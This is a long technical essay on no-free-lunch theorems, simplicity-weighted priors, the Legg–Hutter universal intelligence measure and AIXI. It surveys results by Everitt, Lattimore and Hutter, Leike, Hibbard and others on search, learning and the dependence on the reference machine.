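Search algorithms tie under every scoring rule unless two functions that take the same values equally often have different weights. Everitt and colleagues prove that weighting by simplicity creates such differences when the set of points is large enough. They also prove that the resulting advantage is limited, because some simple functions are hard to search.

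### Needles at simple addresses

Everitt and colleagues give each function a weight proportional to 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the function's values. The program receives the sets X and Y as input, so a function does not count as complex just because it has many points.

The proof of Theorem 15 uses needle functions, which are 1 at a single point (the needle) and 0 everywhere else. These functions all belong to the same block, so a tie would require them to have the same weight. If the needle is at the first point, the program for the function needs only the instruction "1 at the first point, 0 elsewhere", and its length does not grow with the number of points. For most other needles, the program has to include the needle's position.

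At least half of the |X| needle functions need programs longer than log2|X| − 1 bits. The weights of all programs sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so at most |X|/2 programs can be that short or shorter.

Suppose there are 2^30 points, about a billion, and the function with its needle at the first point has a program of at most 10 bits, though the real figure depends on the reference machine. At most 2^29 programs have 29 bits or fewer, so at least half of the needle functions need more than 29 bits. The function with its needle at the first point therefore weighs at least 2^19 (524,288) times as much as each of those functions. If the 10-bit limit holds, the weights can't all be equal when there are more than 2,048 points.

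The first point is only an example. The last and middle points also have short descriptions, so needles there also get extra weight.

Streeter had already shown that weighting by simplicity breaks the tie, in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (2003). His proof works with far fewer points than the later proof by Everitt and colleagues. One example is a function on 100 points whose values alternate between 0 and 1. There are about 10^29 ways to arrange fifty 0s and fifty 1s, so if all had equal weight, each would have less than 2^-96. Any program of 96 bits or fewer that produces the alternating pattern gives it a weight of at least 2^-96, which breaks the tie. With a 96-bit program for the first needle, the proof by Everitt and colleagues would need more than 2^97 points.

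Streeter adds that a similar argument works for any weighting in which functions with longer programs always count for less. So the tie would break even if each extra bit reduced the weight by much less than half.

The tie can also break when simpler functions get no extra weight within a cap on program length. Streeter gives equal weight to every function whose program fits under the cap and none to the rest. If the points are the 65,536 strings of 16 bits and the values are 0 and 1, the tie breaks for caps as high as about 65,500 bits, close to the 65,536 bits needed to list a function's values. The cap must be high enough to include the alternating function. There are then too few programs under the cap to produce every rearrangement of that function, so the set is not closed under permutation.

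He also points out that all algorithms tie only if the values a search has found give no clue about which untested point is more likely to have a high value. Suppose a search has tested 1,000 points in each of two regions, and the values average 0.7 in one region and 0.3 in the other. If all algorithms tie, the next point from either region must be equally likely to have a high value. Most people would bet on the region with the higher average, and weighting by simplicity can justify that bet when a short program explains the difference.

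### Finding the maximum sooner

These proofs guarantee only that there is a difference under at least one scoring rule, which may be one that nobody would use. Streeter acknowledges this and adds that he has not shown that any algorithm beats random search.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also examine search time, the number of tests an algorithm needs to find the maximum. Many functions have their maximum at the first point and many others have theirs at, say, the thousandth, so this analysis requires comparing the total weight of each group rather than just two needle functions.

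Their Theorem 16 avoids this problem by leaving very few possibilities open. Two algorithms begin by testing every point except the first and a few whose positions have no short description. If any of the values is not 0, both continue in the same way. If all are 0, one algorithm tests the first point and then one of those few, while the other tests them in reverse order.

When X is large, a maximum at the first point is now much more likely. The weight of the function whose only 1 is there does not shrink as X grows. A function with a 1 at another remaining point needs a program long enough to identify that point, and only a few such functions fit the results so far. The algorithm that tests the first point sooner therefore has the shorter average search time.

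The saving in this proof is tiny. If there are 2^30 points and both algorithms leave two hard-to-describe points until the end, they behave identically for 1,073,741,821 tests, and the better one then saves at most one test. But the proof is designed only to show that a difference exists, and other differences may be much larger. In the example above, an algorithm that leaves the first point until last needs 2^30 tests on a function with a weight of at least 2^-10. That function alone adds at least a million tests to the algorithm's average.

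### Guessing labels

Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar result for supervised learning. Each string of n bits has the label 0 or 1, and the learner knows all but a fixed number of the labels. Their simplicity weighting is close to 2^-K, but it adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a function's labels, not just the shortest. Under uniform weighting, every learner gets half of the remaining labels wrong on average. Under the simplicity weighting, some learner does better if n is large enough.

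Lattimore and Hutter's learner checks whether every label it has received is 1 and, if so, guesses 1 for the rest. As n grows, the weight of the function that is 1 everywhere stays above a fixed level, while the weight of every other function that fits the evidence shrinks towards zero. If the learner has received any 0s, it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1. At least one of these has an average error of 1/2 or less, since wherever one guess is wrong the other is right. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that the average error falls below 1/2, not by how much.

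They obtain a much stronger result for a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the labels it has received. If the items are simple and the learner receives a small proportion θ of n labels, its error on the rest is at most about

2K/(nθ)

where K is the complexity of the true function. For a rule of 1,000 bits that labels a million items, a learner that sees a tenth of the labels is wrong about at most roughly 2% of the others. This leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.

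The guarantee depends on which labels the learner sees. Suppose the items are the 16 strings of four bits, and an item's label is its first bit. If the learner sees only the eight items that start with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably 0 everywhere, which is wrong for all the other eight. If the training items are chosen by coin tosses, the learner will probably find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that, even with the simplicity weighting, the best learner would do well without a good selection of training items. Their learner is also incomputable because it depends on K, but they suggest that ordinary compression programs could approximate it.

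*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites Lattimore and Hutter's paper for the conclusion that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning on simple data. Search has no equally general guarantee.

### Simple functions that are hard to search

Needle functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, are simple and easy to predict but hard to search. With 1,024 points, a program can specify any needle function with a fixed instruction plus 10 bits for the position, whereas most functions with values 0 and 1 need about 1,024 bits. Always guessing 0 predicts the value correctly at every point but one. Finding the needle is hard because each 0 rules out only the point just tested. If all needles are equally likely, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives an average of (|X| + 1)/2 tests, where |X| is the number of points, or 512.5 tests for 1,024 points.

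This problem persists under simplicity weighting as the set of points grows, because the total weight of the needle functions stays roughly the same. Doubling the number of points doubles the number of needle functions, but it also adds about one bit to the program for a typical needle function, which halves its weight.

Every needle function has at least a certain minimum weight. Everitt and colleagues use this in Theorem 22 to show that every algorithm's average search time grows in proportion to |X|, the number of points in the search space. If these minimum weights add up to 1/1,000, every algorithm needs at least 500 tests on average for a million points and 500,000 for a billion. This bound also applies to the best possible algorithm for the simplicity weighting, which is incomputable.

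Needle functions with needles at simple positions have extra weight. This breaks the tie, because an algorithm can save time by testing those positions early. But most needles are at positions with no short description, and no order of testing finds all of those quickly. An algorithm can therefore beat random search only by a constant factor, although that factor may be large.

Theorem 18 gives another limit, which applies to computable algorithms and does not rely on needles. For any such algorithm, a program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output the function on which it does worst. For example, if an algorithm tests three points in the order A, B, C, its worst function is 001, because it finds the 1 only on the last test. The program would take impractically long to run for large sets of points, but K measures only its length. That length does not depend on the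 number of points, because the program consists of the search algorithm and some fixed instructions.

Every computable algorithm therefore has a worst function whose weight stays above a fixed constant. The algorithm tests all |X| points before it finds that function's maximum, so its average search time is at least that constant multiplied by |X|.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this. If the algorithm's description is 100 bits long, they estimate the constant at around 2^-100. With 2^30 points, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 2^-70 tests, which is useless because every search needs at least one. The bound exceeds one test only with more than 2^100 points. They make the same point about the constant for needle functions, and conclude that there is "little need to be too gloomy".

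### Environments built to defeat an agent

Theorem 18 matters most for scores that can get worse without limit as problems grow. Υ is not one of them, because an agent can lose at most 1 in any environment. But an environment's program can still contain the agent it defeats, which corresponds to a common objection. The forum post *General intelligence test* argues that truly general intelligence is impossible, because a smarter being could always design an environment that penalises a particular algorithm.

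If the agent π is computable, the designer does not have to be smarter than π to make it fail. The environment can contain a copy of π, calculate what π would do in each round, and give a reward of 2^-k in round k only if the agent does something else. In this environment π earns nothing, while an agent that always chooses differently from π earns a total of 1.

The program for this environment takes about K(π) bits for a copy of π, plus a fixed number for the other instructions. If the copy takes 1,000 bits, the other instructions take 50, and no shorter program exists, the environment has a weight of 2^-1050, or about 10^-316. This is the most that the environment can lower π's score. A more complex agent loses less in such an environment, because the copy makes the program longer and the weight smaller.

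Simple agents can lose more. If an agent always takes the same action, a very short program can specify an environment that rewards only a different action, so that environment has a lot of weight.

Legg proved the corresponding result for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Every computable predictor gets some sequence of 0s and 1s wrong at every step, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite bit. The complexity of this sequence exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. If the predictor guesses at random, it is still right no more than about half the time, because the program can output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

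A computable predictor therefore has to be complex to be powerful. If it can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to n, its own complexity must be at least about n, because otherwise the sequence built to defeat it would be one it can learn. Legg also shows that such predictors exist and need to be only slightly more complex than this.

Much shorter programs can specify some hostile environments, because these programs do not have to contain the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes environments in which the first action determines all future reward. One action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A short program can specify such an environment, and any agent that starts with the wrong action gets no reward, including AIXI if it starts that way.

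But the same environment with the two actions swapped takes a program of about the same length, and there the agent receives the maximum reward. This gain largely offsets the agent's loss in the original environment, so only the difference between the two environments' weights affects its ranking. To show that an agent has a low Υ, one therefore has to consider the environments that help it as well as those that harm it.

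Leike uses similar environments to prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, then after some history one is more likely than the other to take a certain action. An environment can reproduce that history and then give the maximum reward forever if the agent takes that action, and nothing if it does not. The environment only has to contain the history and the action, not either agent. Edmonds and Gershenson were therefore right that every algorithm has blind spots, and the ranking of agents depends entirely on how much weight each blind spot has.

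Legg and Hutter give an example of a sensible agent that fails. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

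Υ reduces this problem by giving more weight to games with shorter programs, rather than weighting all games equally. The program for the deadly game must specify everything in the ordinary game, plus the shooting and the round in which it happens. If these additions take 20 bits, the ordinary game has about a million times as much weight. An agent that learns to say yes therefore gains far more from the ordinary game than it loses from the deadly one.

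### Is there a cap on computable agents?

Legg and Hutter suggested that a more general no-free-lunch theorem might limit how high computable agents can score on Υ. For each computable agent, environments can be built to defeat it, but this does not create a common limit below AIXI's score.

Leike proves that computable agents can come as close as one likes to the maximum score. Such an agent stores a table of what AIXI would do in the first m rounds, for every possible history, and does anything at all after that. The table is finite, so a program can contain it even though no program can calculate AIXI's choices in general. Leike discounts later rewards, so if m is large enough, the rounds after the table ends hardly affect the score.

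Legg and Hutter's measure does not discount rewards at a fixed rate, but the argument still works. AIXI's score is the sum of its average rewards in each round, where the average is weighted across all environments. These averages are never negative and add up to at most 1, so the first m rounds account for all but a tiny part of the total if m is large enough. An agent that copies AIXI in those rounds earns as much as AIXI does in them, so its score is almost as high.

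The table can be enormous. Suppose each action has four possible responses, each consisting of an observation and a reward. An agent that memorises 20 rounds then needs about 366 billion entries, one for each sequence of responses it might have received before an action. If no environment gave a reward above 2^-k in round k, the rewards after round 20 would total less than one millionth. Υ also includes environments that give rewards much later, so some agents that score close to the maximum would need far larger tables. The proof shows that suitable tables exist but gives no practical way to find them.

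Legg and Hutter would not object to calling such an agent intelligent. In reply to a different criticism, they write that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an unfeasibly large look-up table, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

They had also suggested that if humans scored above a limit for feasible machines, humans would have to contain some incomputable element. Leike's theorem rules out this inference for machines limited only by computability, because for any score below the maximum, some computable agent scores higher. A limit based on memory or speed could still exist, but exceeding it would show only that humans had more memory or speed than those machines.

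The best agent whose program has n bits or fewer falls short of AIXI by a definite amount, because there are only finitely many such programs and, as Leike notes, no computable agent reaches the maximum. This shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows, because longer programs can contain larger tables.

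## Is there a good reason to weight by simplicity?

Weighting by simplicity gives some algorithms an advantage, but so does any weighting that is not block uniform. Suppose a function's weight doubled with each extra bit in its shortest program, which is possible on a finite set. Among needle functions, those with the needle at an easily described point, such as the first or last, would have the least weight. An algorithm that tested those points last would find the needle sooner on average than one that tested them first, whereas the opposite is true when simpler functions have more weight.

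Wolpert objects that Lattimore and Hutter's paper on supervised learning simply assumes a particular prior, which is a weighting of problems by how probable they are before any evidence. Their prior favours short programs, and they then show that some learners do better under it. The no-free-lunch theorems never ruled that out. A defender of Υ therefore needs a separate argument for weighting by simplicity.

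### Rewarding Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that their measure rewards the use of Occam's razor. They argue that after a finite number of observations, many hypotheses about the environment still fit, so the agent needs another principle to choose between them. Intelligence tests already reward the razor. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, people choose the shape that continues a pattern, and the simplest rule that explains the pattern gives the correct answer.

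Weighting by simplicity is a reasonable way to capture what people mean by "intelligence". Most people would think less of someone who continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58. But 10 is the correct answer only because the test writer chose it, so the example isn't evidence that simple hypotheses are more often true.

The game with the twenty $10 notes has the same limitation. Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent player takes the action most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if the player is then shot on the thirteenth note. But the action most likely to succeed depends on how common each version of the game is. If deadly questioners greatly outnumbered harmless ones, players who said no on the thirteenth note would score higher on a measure designed for that world. The example assumes that simple games are more common and does not support that assumption.

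The argument also leaves open how much extra weight simplicity should get. Suppose the formula that gives 58 needs a program 30 bits longer than the rule that gives 10. If each extra bit halves the weight, 10 gets about a billion times as much weight as 58. If each extra bit takes off only 1%, 10 is still favored, but it gets only about 1.35 times as much weight.

The number of environments with a complexity of n bits grows almost as fast as 2^n. If an environment's weight depends only on its complexity, the weight must therefore shrink almost as fast as 2^-n, or the total weight will be infinite. Even reducing the weight by 40% for each added bit would not be enough. This is a good reason to use Legg and Hutter's rate, provided that complexity is the right basis for the weights.

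### Treating all programs alike

Everitt and colleagues offer a reason to base the weights on complexity. They assume that some unknown program generated the problem and that we have no reason to favour one program over another. If a fair coin decides each bit of the program, a particular function has probability 2^-K, up to a constant factor, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. They regard the assumption as weak because many people believe that a computer could simulate the universe.

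However, the original no-free-lunch theorem also relies on equal treatment, since it gives every function the same weight. With three points and two values, there are eight functions, and each gets a weight of 1/8. Suppose instead that a toy language has four programs, in which 0 produces 000, 10 produces 111, 110 produces 100 and 111 produces 000 again. If coin tosses choose the bits of the program, 000 gets a weight of 5/8, 111 gets 1/4 and 100 gets 1/8. The functions 100 and 010 are no longer tied, because no program produces 010. Assuming that a program generated the function doesn't settle which weighting is right, since all eight functions are computable.

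A better argument against weighting all functions equally, from Everitt and colleagues, is that nearly all functions are close to random. Among functions with values 0 and 1, fewer than two in a million can be computed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than a plain list of their values. Someone who weights all functions equally is therefore almost certain there is no pattern to find.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* defends the program-based weighting by arguing that it depends less on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 2 metres. The probability that the side is under 1 metre is 1/2 if we treat all lengths alike, but 1/4 if we treat all areas alike. Weighting by 2^-K limits such conflicts because a short program can convert a length into an area, so the two descriptions differ in complexity by at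 most the length of that program. But if the program is 20 bits long, the weights can still differ by a factor of about a million.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the fair coin matters. The prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a sequence, where a program's weight is the probability of getting its bits by flipping a fair coin. Suppose the coin instead gives a 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35 and a program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion, although both are ten bits long. Yet across all suitable reference machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same set of priors as the fair one. Any of Solomonoff's priors can therefore be written in a form in which short programs don't automatically get more weight.

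Everitt and colleagues also write that their weighting favours structure "without favouring any particular class of functions". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the weighting favours functions with short programs. It does give some weight to every class that a program can describe. If a 50-bit program can generate examples of a class, such as repeating patterns, the class as a whole gets roughly 2^-50 of the weight or more. But a function that depends on the street map of a particular city gets very little weight, because its program must contain the relevant parts of the map, even though the function is highly structured and useful to the people who live there.

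### Why a good prior for prediction may be a poor way to score agents

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's prior predicts well because of dominance, not because it favours simplicity. Dominance means that, for any computable predictor, the prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the predictor gives it. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log2 p bits when it gave probability p to what happened, so that a confident correct prediction adds almost no loss. If a mixture of predictors gives one of them an initial weight of w, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than −log2 w bits. With a weight of 2^-100, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

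Any weight above zero gives a guarantee of this kind. A weighting that gave chess the most weight would have its smallest excess on chess and larger ones elsewhere. Dominance is therefore a reason to give every computable possibility some weight, but not a reason to give the simplest ones the most.

The guarantee is also less useful for Υ than for prediction. A predictor that starts with poor weights can correct them as evidence comes in, but Υ keeps its initial weights. If an environment has a weight of 2^-1000, success in it adds at most 2^-1000 to an agent's score, even if we later find that such environments are common.

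Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defences of the prior conflict with each other. Defenders respond to the worry that the prior depends on the reference machine by pointing out that different versions almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. They respond to the worry that no computer can calculate the prior by pointing out that computers can approximate it.

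However, the approximations need not converge. Neth uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which works like Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Any computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and they may then move towards complete disagreement even when given the same data. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would be the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

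Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the prior is almost empty. For any prediction method that a computer can run, someone could choose a reference machine and a limit on computing time under which the method counts as an approximation. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their method makes and where those assumptions hold.

### Are environments questions or answers?

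Hibbard objects that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, but Υ applies it to questions. When a predictor looks for a program that matches its data, the program is an answer, and shorter answers are better. In Υ, the program specifies an environment, which is a question for the agent. He suggests that longer programs specify harder questions and so arguably deserve more weight, as harder exam questions earn more marks.

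Environments with longer programs are not always harder, though. In Legg and Hutter's example of a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, every agent is optimal. Conversely, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but playing well is difficult. The objection is more convincing if it concerns difficulty instead of length. A test of agents could then give the most weight to environments in which no simple agent does well.

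Hibbard gives two replies. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so if the total weight is finite, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. But this only requires the weights to fall eventually, so they could rise until programs reached a million bits and fall after that.

The reply also fails for a finite set of environments. In Hibbard's finite model, complex environments can have more weight than simple ones. With two actions, one observation and two possible rewards, there are 4 machines with one state, 256 with two states and 46,656 with three. If each of these machines has the same weight, those with three states have 99.4% of the total, and one could choose weights that favoured them even more.

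Hibbard's second reply is that random coin tosses are more likely to produce short programs, and that we may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur. Under this reply, Υ is a forecast of how much reward an agent would earn in a randomly chosen environment, whereas under the objection it is an exam. Legg and Hutter's informal definition refers only to "a wide range of environments", which fits both readings. If Υ is a forecast, the case for weighting by simplicity depends on whether the environments agents actually face tend to be simple.

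### Are real problems simple?

Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson looked for evidence in real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by using neural networks to compress the labels in datasets. If a trained network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, storing that label takes about 0.15 bits. The total size of the encoded labels, the compressed network and the decoding program is an upper limit on the complexity of the labelling.

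This total was well below the length of a plain list of labels for most of the tables of data tested, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Random labels would almost never compress this much, since the probability of shortening a random string by 100 bits is at most 2^-99.

Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem based on compression. Suppose a million items are each randomly given one of two labels, and a classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe. Its loss, which is higher when it gives less probability to the correct labels, will almost certainly be at most about 1% lower than the loss from guessing, even if the classifier was fitted to those same labels.

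Next, they tested whether networks favour simplicity outside the field they were designed for. They turned rows of data on subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted well, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The trained network was simple enough to guarantee most of its accuracy on new data.

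GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, also favoured simple sequences. The researchers generated the sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i runs from 0 to 3. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced repetitive strings of 0s and 1s much more often than coin tosses would.

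Sterkenburg describes a later study (2025) that found a similar bias toward simple functions in another type of network. Mingard and colleagues set the network's parameters at random and recorded which function of true-or-false inputs it computed. The probability of each function roughly followed 2^-C, where C is a measure of complexity based on a standard file-compression method. The way they drew the parameters made little difference.

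Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doubts that it supports Solomonoff's prior. Every predictor favours sequences that are short in some code, so every predictor has a simplicity bias of some kind. Explaining why networks work well requires explaining why their particular code suits the data people give them.

The evidence from real data has a similar gap. It is strong evidence against weighting all labellings equally, at least for the datasets people study, which they usually choose because they expect to find a pattern. But these labellings are simple only compared with random ones. If the shortest program for labelling a million photographs took 10,000 bits, it would be about a hundred times shorter than a program for random two-way labels. The labelling would still have a weight of only 2^-10000, so performance on it would make almost no difference to Υ. The experiments therefore support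 giving more weight to structured environments, but not giving the very simplest ones as much as Υ does.

Wolpert would also object to using past success as evidence. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms, and supposes that Smith's have usually done better. If all possible universes count equally, Jones's algorithms will do better from now on in as many of them as Smith's will. The same applies to Occam's razor, so its past success does not prove that it will keep working. This is the problem of induction, and it affects all learning from experience, including any rival to the razor. Wolpert notes that a weaker assumption, that an algorithm does better on average as it receives more data, can justify one form of the razor.

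The two sides also seem to disagree about cross-validation, which Wolpert considers unjustified without an assumption about which problems are likely. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone uses 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models, there is a more than 99% chance that the winner's error rate on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back ones. Both can be right, because the calculation justifies trusting a good result but doesn't guarantee that any model will get one. If the labels were random, the winner would be wrong about half the time on both the held-back examples and new ones.

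### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025, no-free-lunch arguments came up in a public dispute between Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

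Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They cite Wolpert and Macready's theorem against any definition that covers all computable tasks. They add that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They therefore label Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible".

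Neither argument works against Υ. The first fails for the same reason as Edmonds's objection: a high Υ requires only a high average. The energy argument relies on the assumption that every task needs a similar share of the agent's energy, but Hibbard pointed out in 2008 that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first 20 environments would account for all but a millionth of the total. An agent with limited energy could concentrate on those. Doing well in them might still take more computing power than anyone has, but that would be a separate argument.

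Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. This is also a weighting, in which only important tasks count. It avoids giving most of the weight to trivial environments, but somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

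## Does the ranking depend on the language in which simplicity is measured?

Universal intelligence also involves a choice about which tasks matter, though a less visible one. An environment's weight depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which K is measured. The usual defence is that, by the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant.

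### A constant in the exponent

The proof of the theorem uses an interpreter, which is a program that lets one machine run programs written for another. Suppose an interpreter of c bits, written in LISP, can run any Python program. If we put it in front of the shortest Python program for an object, we get a LISP program for the same object. The object's K in LISP is therefore at most c bits more than its K in Python. Similarly, a LISP interpreter written in Python limits how much the object's K in Python can exceed its K in LISP. Both limits depend on the two languages but not on the object.

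*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the theorem does not cover every universal machine. One exception is a machine that can run any program but requires the user to enter the program's number as a row of ones. Program number 1,000,000 then takes a million ones instead of about 20 bits, and the gap grows with the program's number, so no fixed constant covers it.

For very complex objects, the constant hardly matters. If c is 10,000 bits, it is a hundred-millionth of the K of a typical record of a trillion coin tosses. But Υ gets most of its value from environments with short programs, whose K may be far less than 10,000 bits. Sterkenburg adds that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference in K as large as one likes.

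The constant also appears in an exponent, because each environment's weight is 2^-K. A shift of up to c bits multiplies or divides a weight by up to 2^c. If one environment's program becomes c bits shorter and another's becomes c bits longer, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 4^c. If c is 100, that factor is about 10^60.

Much smaller shifts can reorder agents. Suppose agent A earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another, agent B does the reverse, and they earn the same everywhere else. On one machine, the environment where A earns 1 has a K of 10 bits and the other has a K of 12, so A is ahead. On a second machine, the values are 13 and 11, so B is ahead, although neither K has changed by more than three bits.

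Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. An ideal predictor's total error on a sequence is limited to roughly the sequence's K, so changing the machine raises that limit by at most about c, however long the sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that this guarantee is weaker for predictors that only approximate the ideal. If a predictor is trained on one machine's weighting and tested on another's, the limit on its error includes the approximation error multiplied by 4^c, which is about a trillion when c is 20 bits.

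### Giving one environment half the weight

Hibbard showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect Υ. He proved in Proposition 1 that for any computable environment μ and any ε > 0, some reference machine gives every agent a score between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's expected reward in μ alone.

To build the machine, he starts with an ordinary one and makes the single bit 1 the complete program for μ, so K(μ) is one bit and μ has a weight of 1/2. Every ordinary program still works, but only with a row of zeros in front of it, as in the example with the 64 goals. If the row is long enough, the combined weight of all the other environments is less than ε.

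For example, if μ is a series of chess games, Deep Blue easily outscores Legg's agent that can predict only 0000… and 1111…, which reverses their usual ranking.

Hibbard also applied the construction to AIXI. A finite table of what AIXI does in its first n steps can be used to define an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives some other agent the maximum. If that environment gets half the weight and most of the reward comes early, the other agent can outscore AIXI. The result that AIXI has the highest Υ holds only when AIXI and the measure use the same machine, so this does not contradict it.

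Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, use a similar construction to calculate some scores exactly. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and start with a machine on which negating an environment's rewards leaves its K unchanged. They then alter the machine so that one chosen environment has a K of 1 bit and its negated twin has a K of 2 bits. For reward-blind agents, all the other pairs of environments cancel out, and Υ is (1/2 − 1/4)V = V/4, where V is the agent's expected reward in the chosen environment.

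In one of their environments, the Garden of Eden, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses that reward if it ever takes a forbidden action. An agent that never takes the action scores 1/4, and one that always takes it scores 0. Their construction works equally well with the two lengths swapped. The first agent then scores −1/4 and the second still scores 0, so the ranking reverses even though no environment's K has changed by more than one bit.

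With the same machine, an agent that takes the forbidden action 1% of the time and one that takes it 99% of the time both score 0, because each is certain to take it eventually. After 100 steps, the first has a 37% chance of having kept its reward, while the second has almost no chance. Alexander and Pedersen respond by letting scores include infinitely small numbers, though they accept that discounting later rewards would also separate the two agents. They conjecture that similar paradoxes occur with more familiar machines, but they can't give an example because the sum that defines Υ is too hard to evaluate.

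### A machine on which every agent ties

Hibbard wondered whether some reference machine would give all agents the same score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct one for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. They call the resulting weighting the indifference prior.

Suppose there are two actions, L and R. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a scrambling string and passes the rest to an ordinary machine. If the first bit is 1, the new machine swaps L and R at the first step, before the environment receives the action. The second bit does the same for the second step, and so on.

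Let m be 2, and let p be an ordinary program for an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent chooses L. On the new machine, 00p, 01p, 10p and 11p are all valid programs of the same length, so they have equal weight. The table shows the total rewards of the agent that always chooses L and of the responsive agent, which switches to R if L gives no reward.

| Scrambling string | Actions that pay | Always L | Responsive |
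|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | L, then L | 2 | 2 |
| 01 | L, then R | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | R, then L | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | R, then R | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

The same happens with every program and every agent. Each step has its own scrambling bit, and nothing the agent has seen gives information about the next bit, so the environment is equally likely to receive L or R whatever the agent chooses. Every agent therefore earns, on average, what it would have earned on the ordinary machine by tossing a coin for each action.

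On this machine, no agent has an advantage over another during the m steps, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, even though the simplicity weighting still halves a program's weight for each extra bit and includes every computable environment. Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds therefore fails here.

Leike and Hutter's version of Υ adds up the weights of all the programs for an environment. The tie also holds when only the shortest program counts, the case Hibbard had difficulty with. Changing the first m bits of a program for one scrambled version of an environment gives an equally long program for any other version, so all the versions have the same K.

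### A machine that favours one policy

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the dogmatic prior, can be built to favour any single computable policy. They define an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent departs from it, the environment gives zero reward forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε.

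If ε is 0.01, an agent that maximises expected reward under this weighting starts out about 99% sure that it will receive no further reward if it disobeys. Suppose it expects the policy to earn 0.3 of the maximum future reward. Any other action can be worth at most about 0.01, because it has only about a 1% chance of earning any reward. The agent therefore obeys, and will consider disobeying only if the policy's expected future reward falls to about 0.01 or less.

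Experience does not correct this belief, because while the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations and rewards. A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent learns only what its own action led to. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem for prediction.

The resulting behaviour can be very poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI might follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. With slot machines, it might keep playing the first one that pays anything. The threat fails only if the agent maximises just the next reward.

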